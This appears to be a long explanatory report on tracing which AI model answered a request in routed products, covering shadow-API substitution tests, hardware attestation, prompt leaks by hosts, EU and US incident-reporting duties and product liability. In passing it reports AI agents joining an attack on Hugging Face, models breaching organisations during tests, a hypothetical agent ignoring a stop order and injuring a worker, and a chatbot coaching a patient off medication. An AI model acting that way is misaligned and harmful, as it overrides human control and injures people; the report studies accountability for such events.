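*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the developers do not sell them. The study tested 24 endpoints from three resellers with LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. Eleven endpoints failed this test. Two endpoints that offered GPT-5 gave answers closer to those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

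To check their methods, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three that served the advertised model and three that served a substitute. LLMmap missed 5% of the substitutions, and Model Equality Testing missed 18.67%. LLMmap also wrongly flagged 3% of the cases with no substitution. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 reseller endpoints would fail by chance, on average.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions in a medical exam correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through the three resellers, even though LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. The resellers might have changed the model's settings or instructions, or served a different model that LLMmap could not distinguish from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An endpoint can therefore pass an identity test and still give much worse medical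 answers than the model named in its log entry.

A more recent test, described in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), asks models to pick an item from a short list, such as a number, a letter or a colour. Each model picks some items more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. Suppose the genuine model picks blue in 800 of 1,000 answers. An endpoint running it the same way should pick blue about 40 times in 50, so an endpoint that picks it only 20 times is probably different in some respect.

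Miao and colleagues asked five such questions 50 times each, making 250 requests per audit. They ran a statistical test on each question and combined the results so that one strong difference counts even if the other four questions show none. The audit needs 5,000 stored answers from the genuine model, which the tester can reuse. For the four models examined most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

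The test often flagged the same model as a substitute when Miao and colleagues changed only its system prompt or settings. Adding an instruction to answer directly or in a fixed format made the test flag DeepSeek's model in at least 99% of audits. A company should therefore test the endpoint without its own system prompt, using the same settings as for the reference. If the endpoint still fails, the company should ask the host what else has changed before alleging a substitution.

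### What an output test can add about one past answer

None of these tests could establish that Model C wrote the answer about ibuprofen and warfarin, because they compare hundreds of answers and the investigator has only one. They also examine the endpoint only on the day of the test. Zhang and colleagues caution that an endpoint that passes during one period may serve a different model later.

Miao and colleagues can estimate what share of an endpoint's answers comes from a substitute model, including a fallback that the host has declared. In simulations with an even mix of two models, the typical error was about six percentage points with 250 requests and three with 1,000. But even knowing that exactly 20% of answers came from a fallback model would not show whether a particular answer did.

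A text classifier, a program trained to recognise each model's style, can try to identify which model wrote a single answer. Earlier research cited by Cai and colleagues found that such classifiers were about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate at telling larger from smaller models in the same series. In Cai and colleagues' own tests, they did no better than guessing at telling a model from its compressed copy.

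Accuracy of 80% is less useful than it sounds if one model writes most of the answers. Suppose a large model writes 90% of the answers and a small one from the same series writes 10%, and the classifier attributes the harmful answer to the small model. The probability that it is right is:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 31%

The large model is still more likely to have produced the answer. The classifier also needs thousands of sample texts from each candidate version, and nobody can collect them after the developer has withdrawn that version.

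A company can prepare for this problem by testing its endpoints regularly and keeping the results. If the endpoint for Model C passed on 10 November and again on 17 November, the log entry for 12 November is more credible, though another model could have been substituted briefly in between. The company can also compare later answers with the saved ones to test whether the endpoint has changed.

### What hardware attestation would add

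Attestation would provide stronger evidence than an output test because it does not depend on how the model writes. The host runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that outside software cannot alter. The hardware computes a hash of the software and model weights loaded there and signs the result. A customer can compare this with the published hash of the genuine model.

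Recent Nvidia chips support this, and Cai and colleagues measured how much it slows a small Llama model. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by about 3% and the wait for the first token rose by about 16%. With a single request, throughput fell by about 15%. A busy service could probably accept these slowdowns.

The greater obstacle is that hosts have to adopt the technology. Someone also has to publish trustworthy hashes of the weights and open the serving software to inspection, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for that trust but are too slow for large models. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

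To prove which model gave a past answer, the host would have to sign a statement for each response, covering the model's hash and the text, and the product company would have to save it with the log entry. A general statement that the host runs Model C in a protected environment would not be enough, because the router might have sent the request elsewhere. In the Vienna case, a signed statement for the response would prove that the August version of Model C produced the text, but it would not explain why the router chose that model.

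### OpenRouter, Novita and the wrong host

A log can also record the correct model but the wrong host. OpenRouter, the gateway in the BoltAI complaint, passes requests to outside companies that host models. One of them was Novita, which offered models from the Chinese developer MiniMax. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, Novita said in November 2026 that a routing misconfiguration had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own API. The problem lasted from 28 May to 11 November and affected some requests that came through OpenRouter. IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* gives the same dates.

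A customer's log for such a request might name a MiniMax model and list Novita as the host. The model name could be correct, since MiniMax's API presumably ran the requested model, in which case the same system card would apply. But MiniMax had received the prompt, so its safeguards and data practices mattered too. An output test would probably not have revealed that the answer came from MiniMax's API, because such tests usually compare a host's outputs with those from the developer's own API.

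HD Moore, head of research at the security company Dragos, led an experiment that sent nearly two million prompts to AI providers between July and November, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The prompts contained unique web addresses and fake credentials, so any attempt to use one showed that someone had seen the prompt. Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider, and sent identical requests through different resellers to see which routes leaked, as UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains.

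Dragos sent MiniMax's models prompts containing links, and two or three days later someone opened many of those links from an internet connection in Singapore. According to ENTER.CO's *La IA china MiniMax abrió enlaces privados enviados en prompts*, which cites Reuters, this happened only when the requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models independently. MiniMax said its security system had collected links from forwarded messages and automatically opened some to check for threats. It said it had not kept whole conversations, had deleted the stored links and had stopped the practice. A customer who chose Novita to keep data away from MiniMax may still have had private links opened.

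OpenRouter said that nobody had breached its own systems and that the leaks had occurred at its providers. It removed three of them and withdrew 125 endpoints from its zero-retention option. ENTER.CO and IT之家 identify the three as Novita, Together AI and Phala. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them. The magazine may have gone to press before ENTER.CO, which lists OpenRouter's official statement among its sources. Together AI and Phala disclosed thefts of prompts and credentials but did not report that requests had been sent to the wrong model or host.

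Some hosts deliberately forward requests to other companies. Atlas Cloud, a US company, told Reuters that it had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore so that its customers' data would not be processed in China. So the provider named in a gateway's record may be a reseller rather than the company that ran the model. Dragos mapped about 2,000 routes and found hundreds that included a system it could not identify, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, a secondhand summary.

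Network Security Magazine advises customers to name the providers they want instead of accepting a gateway's default pool. This narrows the possible hosts, but a contributor to a discussion of OpenRouter on the LessWrong forum points out that it does not guarantee the same model on every request. A customer who had selected only Novita could still have had requests forwarded to MiniMax, so the host is not certain either.

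A planted link can expose such forwarding, and OpenRouter plans to use Dragos's method permanently. However, the test can't detect a company that reads a prompt without opening the link.

A company with affected log entries should add a dated correction to each one rather than overwrite it. The correction should give the host as "Novita or MiniMax", because Novita said that only some requests were misrouted. If an affected entry concerns a harmful answer, the company should ask Novita for its record of that request and ask MiniMax whether it received the request.

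## Reporting an incident when several models were involved

Some incident reports are due within two or three days, often before an investigator knows which model produced the response. The model's developer usually has to file them, although the product company tends to hear of the harm first.

### The EU rules

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* also includes harm that a system "may cause", but the Act's definition covers only harm that has occurred.

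Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The article sets no fixed deadlines, but Commitment 9 of the voluntary Code of Practice does, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A provider that has not signed the Code must still report promptly, and the AI Office would probably compare any delay with the Code's deadlines.

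A signatory's first report gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the material that shows its involvement, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. An analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs, can wait for a later report, as can any related patterns from the developer's monitoring. Those patterns may include near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Code does not require a separate report for a near miss.

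Signatories keep the documentation for at least five years. If a product company deletes its routing log after six months, it could destroy the evidence behind a report that the developer still has to keep.

The Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template's fields follow Commitment 9, but act legal points out that there is no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A developer should state this in the text of the report, because the first report on a routed product may name a different model from the last.

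Article 73 has separate rules for high-risk systems. The system's provider reports the incident to a national market surveillance authority, whichever model was involved. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gives August 2026 as the start date. The Digital Omnibus has since delayed the high-risk rules, so Article 73 has no practical effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

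The draft guidance on Article 73 that the European Commission (2025) published in September does not cover the duty in Article 55. It narrows the Article 73 duty for sectors that already have their own reporting rules. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a financial company would report an AI incident under the Act only if it involved fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions. A company should check for a final version before relying on the draft.

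The European Commission's draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the company realised it was reportable. Any company with a routed product should record these dates, and also the date on which it identified which model had handled the request.

### The three US state laws

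California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four events:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk, which the acts limit to mass casualties or very large property damage.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
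4. A frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The harmful answer about ibuprofen and warfarin in the Vienna case is none of these. It could still be a serious incident in the EU, because two nights in hospital probably count as serious harm to health. If Model C has systemic risk and its developer has signed the Code, the developer would have 15 days to report it.

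The table compares the rules. The California entry follows the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The other two state entries follow the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly. The Article 73 deadlines come from *Reporting Timelines (2/10/15 Days)*, an anonymous online guide, so a company should check them against the Act before the duty begins.

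| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | First report due | Later reports | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Provider of a systemic-risk model, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | No schedule | August 2025 for new models |
| EU, Code of Practice | Signatories, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | At least every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution | Already in use |
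| EU, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents | Follow-up and final reports, in the draft template | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Optional amended report | January 2026 |
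| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Optional amended report | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer, to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Optional amended report | January 2027 |

All three states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

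A product company that is not a frontier developer can still report an incident voluntarily. California's online portal accepts reports from the public as well as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York and Illinois must set up similar channels.

Users are unlikely to learn from these reports which model harmed them, because the three states exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised, aggregated summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

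### When the developer's deadline starts

Under the Code, the deadline runs from when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". If only the product company knows about the harm, its knowledge does not start the developer's deadline. The state laws also depend on what the developer has discovered, determined or learned.

None of these texts specifies whose knowledge within the developer counts. If a message to a general support address goes unread for a week, the developer could argue that it became aware only when its safety staff read the message, but an authority could reply that the company had the facts as soon as it arrived. It is safer to count the reporting period from the message's arrival.

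The Code requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and to tell downstream companies and users about any direct reporting channels. A product company should find the right channel for each developer before an incident occurs, and keep proof of when it sent a notice.

If the developer also runs the router and the product, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT, it receives the complaint and holds the routing log. The developer would find it hard to argue that the reporting deadline had not started because another company had the evidence.

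Under Article 73(2), as adopted in 2024, the provider must report an incident immediately after establishing a likely causal link and, in any event, within 15 days of the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becoming aware of the incident. An employer that used a high-risk routed product could therefore start the provider's deadline by learning of the harm first. The anonymous guide instead describes the deadline as starting once the provider is aware of the incident and has established a likely causal link.

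### A model that could have answered

The Code requires a signatory to report an incident when its model's involvement directly or indirectly led to the harm, or when the signatory establishes or suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that it did. A model's presence in the router's pool is not enough on its own. The Code's test is wider than the EU AI Act's *Recital 115*, which refers to cases where the development or use of a model "causes" a serious incident.

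The Code does not set a numerical threshold for reasonable likelihood. In the version of the Vienna case without a log, the estimate for Model C was 75%, so its developer would have good reason to suspect its model. The other two developers' positions are unclear, since even Model B's 15% is a real possibility but far from likely. They could reasonably ask for the missing records first, as long as they did so at once and noted the date.

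The state laws leave a different gap. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. But the duty covers only incidents "pertaining to" the developer's own frontier models. If every model in the pool is a frontier model, a developer may be certain that an incident occurred but not know whether it pertains to its own model, and therefore whether it has to report the incident.

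California's wording gives a developer more room to wait, because the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident and the act does not mention reasonable belief. A developer could argue that it has not discovered an incident pertaining to its model until it knows that its model handled the request.

An unnecessary report does less harm than a missed one. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the developer can correct it later.

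### What to write when the log is incomplete

The Code requires signatories to report "to the best of their knowledge" and to record what information they do not yet have. An incomplete routing log therefore does not excuse a late report. But the report must identify "the model involved" and describe the material that shows its involvement, so it should name each model the developer suspects and give the evidence for and against its involvement.

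An incident report has to name the model specifically, because "model" in the Code's glossary can mean a particular version, including one with different safeguards. A report that named only the Mythos 5 family would not show whether Fable 5 or the less restricted version was involved.

If two models each wrote part of a harmful reply, the report should name both and mark where the switch happened. The Code also covers indirect involvement, such as when another model searches for information and passes on a false summary. A model that declined the request before writing anything belongs in the chain of events, although it probably did not lead to the harm.

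One routing fault in a product can harm several users. The Code lets a signatory cover similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period, but the deadline for the first incident still applies.

### When the router made the mistake

A router's error alone is not an incident under any of these rules. If the router sends a medical question to an unsuitable model and that model answers correctly, nobody has to report anything. If the model instead gives an answer that causes serious harm, its developer may have to report the incident, because its model produced the answer. On the natural reading of "involvement", the developer of the model that should have answered has nothing to report, because that model never ran.

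The router's part in the event belongs in the root cause analysis, which must cover "failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". This clearly applies to a developer that uses routing as a safeguard. If Anthropic's classifier missed a dangerous biology question and Fable 5.1 answered it, Anthropic would report on Fable 5.1 and describe the classifier's failure. If the product company built the fallback, the developer may not know it existed. The developer would then need the product company's log to complete the analysis, so their contract should give the developer access to it.

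The state laws do not count harm caused by a frontier model in combination with other software as a catastrophic risk if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. A developer might argue that the router was the other software and caused the harm. That argument is weak if the model wrote the dangerous instructions, but stronger if the model gave a harmless answer that the product then sent to the wrong machine.

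For a high-risk system, the distinction hardly matters. The provider reports a malfunction of the whole system, and the router is part of it.

### A worked timeline for two developers

Suppose a product company sells an agent that runs warehouse equipment. The agent sends requests to Developer A's Model A and fails over to Developer B's Model B. Both are frontier models with systemic risk, and both developers have signed the Code. The models are available in all three states, and neither developer has another source of information about the incident.

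On Tuesday 2 March 2027, the agent restarts a conveyor in Rotterdam after staff order it to stop, and a worker needs surgery on her hand. This example assumes that ignoring the order counts as loss of control, a term that none of the state acts defines.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 March | The product company learns of the injury, disconnects the agent and freezes its logs |
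| 1 | 3 March, 10:00 UTC | It notifies both developers that either model may have sent the command |
| 6 | 8 March, 10:00 UTC | The gateway's records show that Model A was overloaded and Model B served; both developers learn this |

The product company's log recorded only the requested model, Model A, so the company could not settle the question on day 0. It asked for the gateway's list of attempts, which took six days to arrive.

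Developer B's deadlines depend on whether the notice on day 1 was enough to start them.

| Developer B's first report | If the notice on 3 March starts the deadline | If the identification on 8 March starts it |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | 6 March, 10:00 UTC | 11 March, 10:00 UTC |
| California | 18 March | 23 March |
| EU Code of Practice | 18 March | 23 March |

Developer B should work to the earlier dates. On day 1 it knew about an injury, a failure to obey a stop order and a pool of only two models. An authority could well regard those facts as enough for a reasonable belief. In that case, the New York and Illinois reports would be due on day 4, two days before anyone identifies the serving model.

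On the cautious reading, Developer A has the same early deadlines, and even more reason to meet them because Model A was the model requested. If it reports by 6 March, it can amend both reports after 8 March to explain that Model A did not serve the request. If it has waited until then, it has nothing to report. In California and the EU, the earlier deadline is 18 March, so it still has time to avoid an unnecessary report.

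The product company has no deadline under any of these rules in March 2027. If the agent were a high-risk system and Article 73 already applied, the company would have to report by 17 March at the latest, even if it had not yet identified the model.

The 24-hour rule would probably not apply, because the company disconnected the agent before contacting the developers. If other warehouses were still using the agent and it might ignore another stop order, both developers would have to consider warning the authorities by 4 March.

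Developer B could file this first report in New York and Illinois on 5 March:

> On 2 March 2027, an AI agent restarted a conveyor at a warehouse in Rotterdam after staff had ordered it to stop. A worker suffered a serious hand injury. The agent can use our Model B or another developer's model. The product company's log shows that the agent requested the other model, but not which model sent the restart command, so we do not yet know whether Model B was involved. If it was, we believe this was a loss of control of a frontier model that caused bodily injury. The incident was not associated with our internal use of the model. The product company has asked the gateway for its records, and we will amend this report when we receive them.

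The report separates the facts of the injury from the open question about Model B, and explains which record would answer that question. It does not say that Model B "may have malfunctioned", because nobody has established that.

By 18 March, Developer B can name Model B in its first report to the AI Office. If the incident is still unresolved, an update is due by 15 April. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. If Developer B completes that work on 30 April, its final report is due by 29 June.

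### The disclosures of July and August 2026

A developer may not learn that its model was involved in an incident until days later, as happened with the attack on Hugging Face. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the Code's five-day deadline for cyberattacks applied to models under test, it would have run from 20 July to 25 July.

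METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Many agents can run on one model, so a report under the Code would also have to match the agents to model versions.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. At least one action was attributed to a named model, Mythos 5, whose malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Outsiders could look up the system card for Mythos 5, but not for the model identified only as internal.

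The state definitions fit such attacks poorly, because they count loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The bill in *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), as introduced in July, has no such condition. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary by a non-lawyer, reads it as requiring a federal report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its test environment. If Congress passed the bill in that form, developers would have to report some escapes before they knew which of their models was responsible.

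## Who answers for the harm: model developer, router operator or product company

Someone hurt by a routed product usually has to bring a claim to get compensation, and several companies could owe it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives the injured person a claim against the manufacturer of a defective product. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between the two, but not that anyone was careless.

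### Which products and losses the directive covers

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the law, gives the date as 9 December, but the European Union corrected the text in May 2026. The new rules therefore cover an assistant launched on 9 December. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

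In the invented Vienna case, the assistant told a user in November 2026 that she could safely take ibuprofen with warfarin. Her claim would fall under the 1985 directive, but an older product could later come under the new one. Under Article 17 of the new directive, the final deadline for claims restarts when a company releases a substantially modified product, which suggests that a substantial modification creates a new product. Adding a model to the pool could qualify if it increases the danger and changes the product's performance in a way the company had not foreseen in its risk assessment.

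Suppose instead that the company launched the assistant in February 2027 and it gave the same answer that May. The directive expressly counts software as a product. A "component" can be intangible, including a digital service that the product needs to work, so a model reached through an API probably counts as one, and so does a router. A company that puts its own name on the product is the manufacturer, even if it trained none of the models.

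The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. Only individuals, not companies, can claim. A user who lost her savings on bad investment advice would have to rely on contract or other national law.

### Who pays first

| Party | When it is liable | Its best defence in a routed product |
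|---|---|---|
| Product company | The product is defective, even if the fault lies in a component it integrated | The product was as safe as people are entitled to expect |
| Model developer | Its model is defective and made the product defective | The defect came from the product's design or the product company's instructions |
| Router operator | Its router is defective and made the product defective | The same |
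| Importer or EU representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | The product was not defective |
| Distributor | Nobody can identify a liable company in the EU | It names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the user's request |

If several companies are liable, the user can claim the whole sum from any of them. The one that pays can then seek a share from the others under national law. As an exception, small software suppliers can ask the product company to give up that right by contract, but no contract can reduce what a company owes the injured person.

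A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect came from software or a software update within the manufacturer's control, and "control" includes consenting to another company supplying a component. A product company that accepts the default pool of models in Microsoft Foundry's router has arguably consented to every model Microsoft adds. If so, it would be liable for a defect introduced by a model it had never tested.

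### What a missing routing log could cost

Once the user shows that her claim is plausible, for example with a screenshot and her hospital records, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and an order for the routing entries of one conversation should easily meet that standard. The court can also protect trade secrets.

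If the company fails to disclose its logs, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. The company can try to rebut both presumptions, but without a log it has little evidence to use.

A company that never kept a log could argue that it had nothing at its disposal to disclose, so the first presumption doesn't apply. The user would then turn to another rule, under which a court must presume a defect, or the causal link, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. A product with three possible models and no record of which one answered is a good candidate for this rule. A company that deleted its log after receiving the complaint would be in a much weaker position than one that never kept a log.

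The log also affects whether the product company can recover the money. Suppose the damages are €60,000. With a log, the user has a 50% chance of winning, and the company can then recover 60% of what it paid from Model C's developer. Without one, the user's chance rises to 80%, and the company recovers nothing because it cannot prove whose model answered. These figures are invented, but they show how the two effects combine:

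Expected cost with a log = 0.5 × €60,000 × 0.4 = €12,000

Expected cost without a log = 0.8 × €60,000 = €48,000

The log can also hurt the company. If it showed that the company's failover rule had sent a health question to an unsuitable model, the user's chance of winning might rise to 90% and the developer might owe nothing. The company's expected cost would then be €54,000, more than with no log. The directive therefore weakens the incentive to keep poor records but does not remove it.

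The user has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The final deadline is ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. A log kept for six months could be deleted long before she sues, but a company that kept its log for the full ten years would have to justify holding personal data that long.

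### How the American suits identify the model

In February 2026 a California judge grouped twelve suits against OpenAI into one proceeding, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs had argued that the first eight cases all involved "the same version of that product", GPT-4o, and harm that arose in or after April 2025.

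The complaints are inconsistent in how they distinguish the model from the product. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) calls GPT-4o the defective product. Tech Justice Law's *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) describes "ChatGPT-4o" as the defective product, sold by one OpenAI company, and GPT-4o as a defective model owned by another. Jane Doe's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) combines a claim about GPT-4o's design with a negligent entrustment claim, which concerns OpenAI's own conduct.

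People can get even the model's name wrong. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide continue alongside a related case in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him as asking in the ruling what "GPT-o4" encourages. He presumably meant GPT-4o, but OpenAI also had a different model, o4-mini.

Several suits blame a change from one model version to another, rather than a switch between models from message to message. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes the allegation that ChatGPT caused Zane Shamblin's mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* reports a claim that earlier versions sometimes refused questions about drugs, while GPT-4o gave more direct guidance. CBS News reports that the user in a suit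 against Google had activated Gemini 2.5 Pro himself. The reported claims in these suits do not include a router choosing the wrong model.

That may change with later deaths. Most of the early cases concern conversations from before OpenAI began moving sensitive messages out of GPT-4o chats in September 2025. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that her parents sued on 27 October, alleging that GPT-4o had helped her stop taking her medication. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between her and ChatGPT. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the chatbot drew up a schedule cutting her dose to zero over about 25 days.

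If Wan was using GPT-4o in January 2026, the router could have sent some of her messages about seizures or fear to another model. Which model answered is therefore a question of fact for each message. If GPT-5 generated some of the harmful answers, a claim that GPT-4o was defective would not cover them, though a claim that ChatGPT was defective might. OpenAI would be the defendant either way, so not knowing which model answered would matter less than in a product built from three companies' models.

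Which model answered would still matter for the evidence and the remedy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes the overdose complaint's allegation that the answers "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics" for its models. A plaintiff can make that argument only with the metrics for the model that answered. The family also wants the court to remove the model from consumer use, which would achieve little if the product could route the same questions to another model with the same fault. OpenAI responded to the Wan suit by saying that she had used a model it has since discontinued.

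American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains that in an early case against Character Technologies, the court let design and warning claims proceed but left that question open, and the parties then reached a settlement. In October 2026, OpenAI argued in a Florida court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In the EU, that argument would fail for any software the new directive covers.

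### What courts have ordered companies to keep

The broadest known order to preserve ChatGPT records came from a copyright case rather than an injury suit. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT outputs, and in June a district judge refused to reconsider the order (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025)). The parties later agreed to end the ongoing duty to preserve outputs as of 26 September 2025, but OpenAI kept the logs it had already set aside (Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025)).

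The order therefore covered GPT-5's first weeks with a router but ended just as users began to complain about safety routing. OpenAI also had to hand over 20 million anonymised logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that the district judge upheld that ruling in January 2026. That sample won't help anyone study the router. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that it runs from December 2022 to November 2024, before GPT-5 existed, and leaves out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats.

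No reported order in the injury suits requires OpenAI to preserve routing data. The February order that grouped the twelve cases paused them and barred motions about evidence until a new judge took over. Access to the conversations can also be in dispute. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). The estate alleges that OpenAI refuses to release the son's full chat history (TechBriefly, *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother*, 2025).

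A lawyer who asks a company to preserve "all chats" may get the text without the routing fields. The request should also list the routing log, the router's settings, the system prompts and the weights of each model version.

### What suppliers offer, and what a contract has to add

A product company that has paid an injured user will try to recover the money from its suppliers, and its contracts with them affect whether it can. Technical documentation is a poor substitute for contract terms because the supplier can usually edit it. It binds the supplier only if the contract makes it part of the agreement, preferably with a dated copy attached.

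| Service | What the supplier has documented or announced | What the contract would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry's router | The chosen model's name in each response; a subset that keeps new models out | A notice period before retirements; the reason for each choice |
| Anthropic's API | The exact name of the fallback model and the attempts made | Notice before the default fallback changes; longer records for sticky turns |
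| OpenRouter | The serving model's name; a choice of hosts | A ban on forwarding requests to undisclosed hosts |
| ChatGPT | A public promise of notice before GPT-4o's retirement | A fixed number of days; the serving model for each message |

In its documentation, Microsoft comes close to saying that it does not promise a fixed list of models for default deployments. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT without a notice period, and saved chats reopened in GPT-5. After protests, as Willison recorded, Sam Altman brought GPT-4o back and promised in an informal post that users would get "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it, but he did not say how many days that meant.

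A label in a gateway's catalogue can also be wrong. OpenRouter withdrew the zero-retention label after the leaks of November 2026 and will restore it only to endpoints that pass new checks, according to ENTER.CO. A customer who chose an endpoint because of that label would want a contractual remedy as well as a notification.

A product company could start from these clauses and have a lawyer adapt them:

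1. **Named models.** "The supplier will answer requests only with the models and versions in Schedule A, and will return the exact version with every response."
2. **Notice.** "The supplier will give 30 days' written notice before it adds, replaces or retires a model, fallback or host. It may make an urgent safety change at once if it notifies the customer within 24 hours."
3. **Hosts.** "The supplier will not forward a request to a company outside Schedule B."
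4. **Records.** "For five years, the supplier will keep the models tried, the serving model, the host and the reason for any switch. It will provide these records within two working days of a request."
5. **Preservation.** "When the customer reports a complaint, the supplier will stop deleting the related records and will keep the model version available for testing."
6. **Evidence.** "The supplier will help the customer comply with a court's disclosure order and will confirm in writing that its records are authentic."
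7. **Reimbursement.** "The supplier will reimburse damages to the extent that they result from an unlisted model, a false model name or a fault in its model or router."

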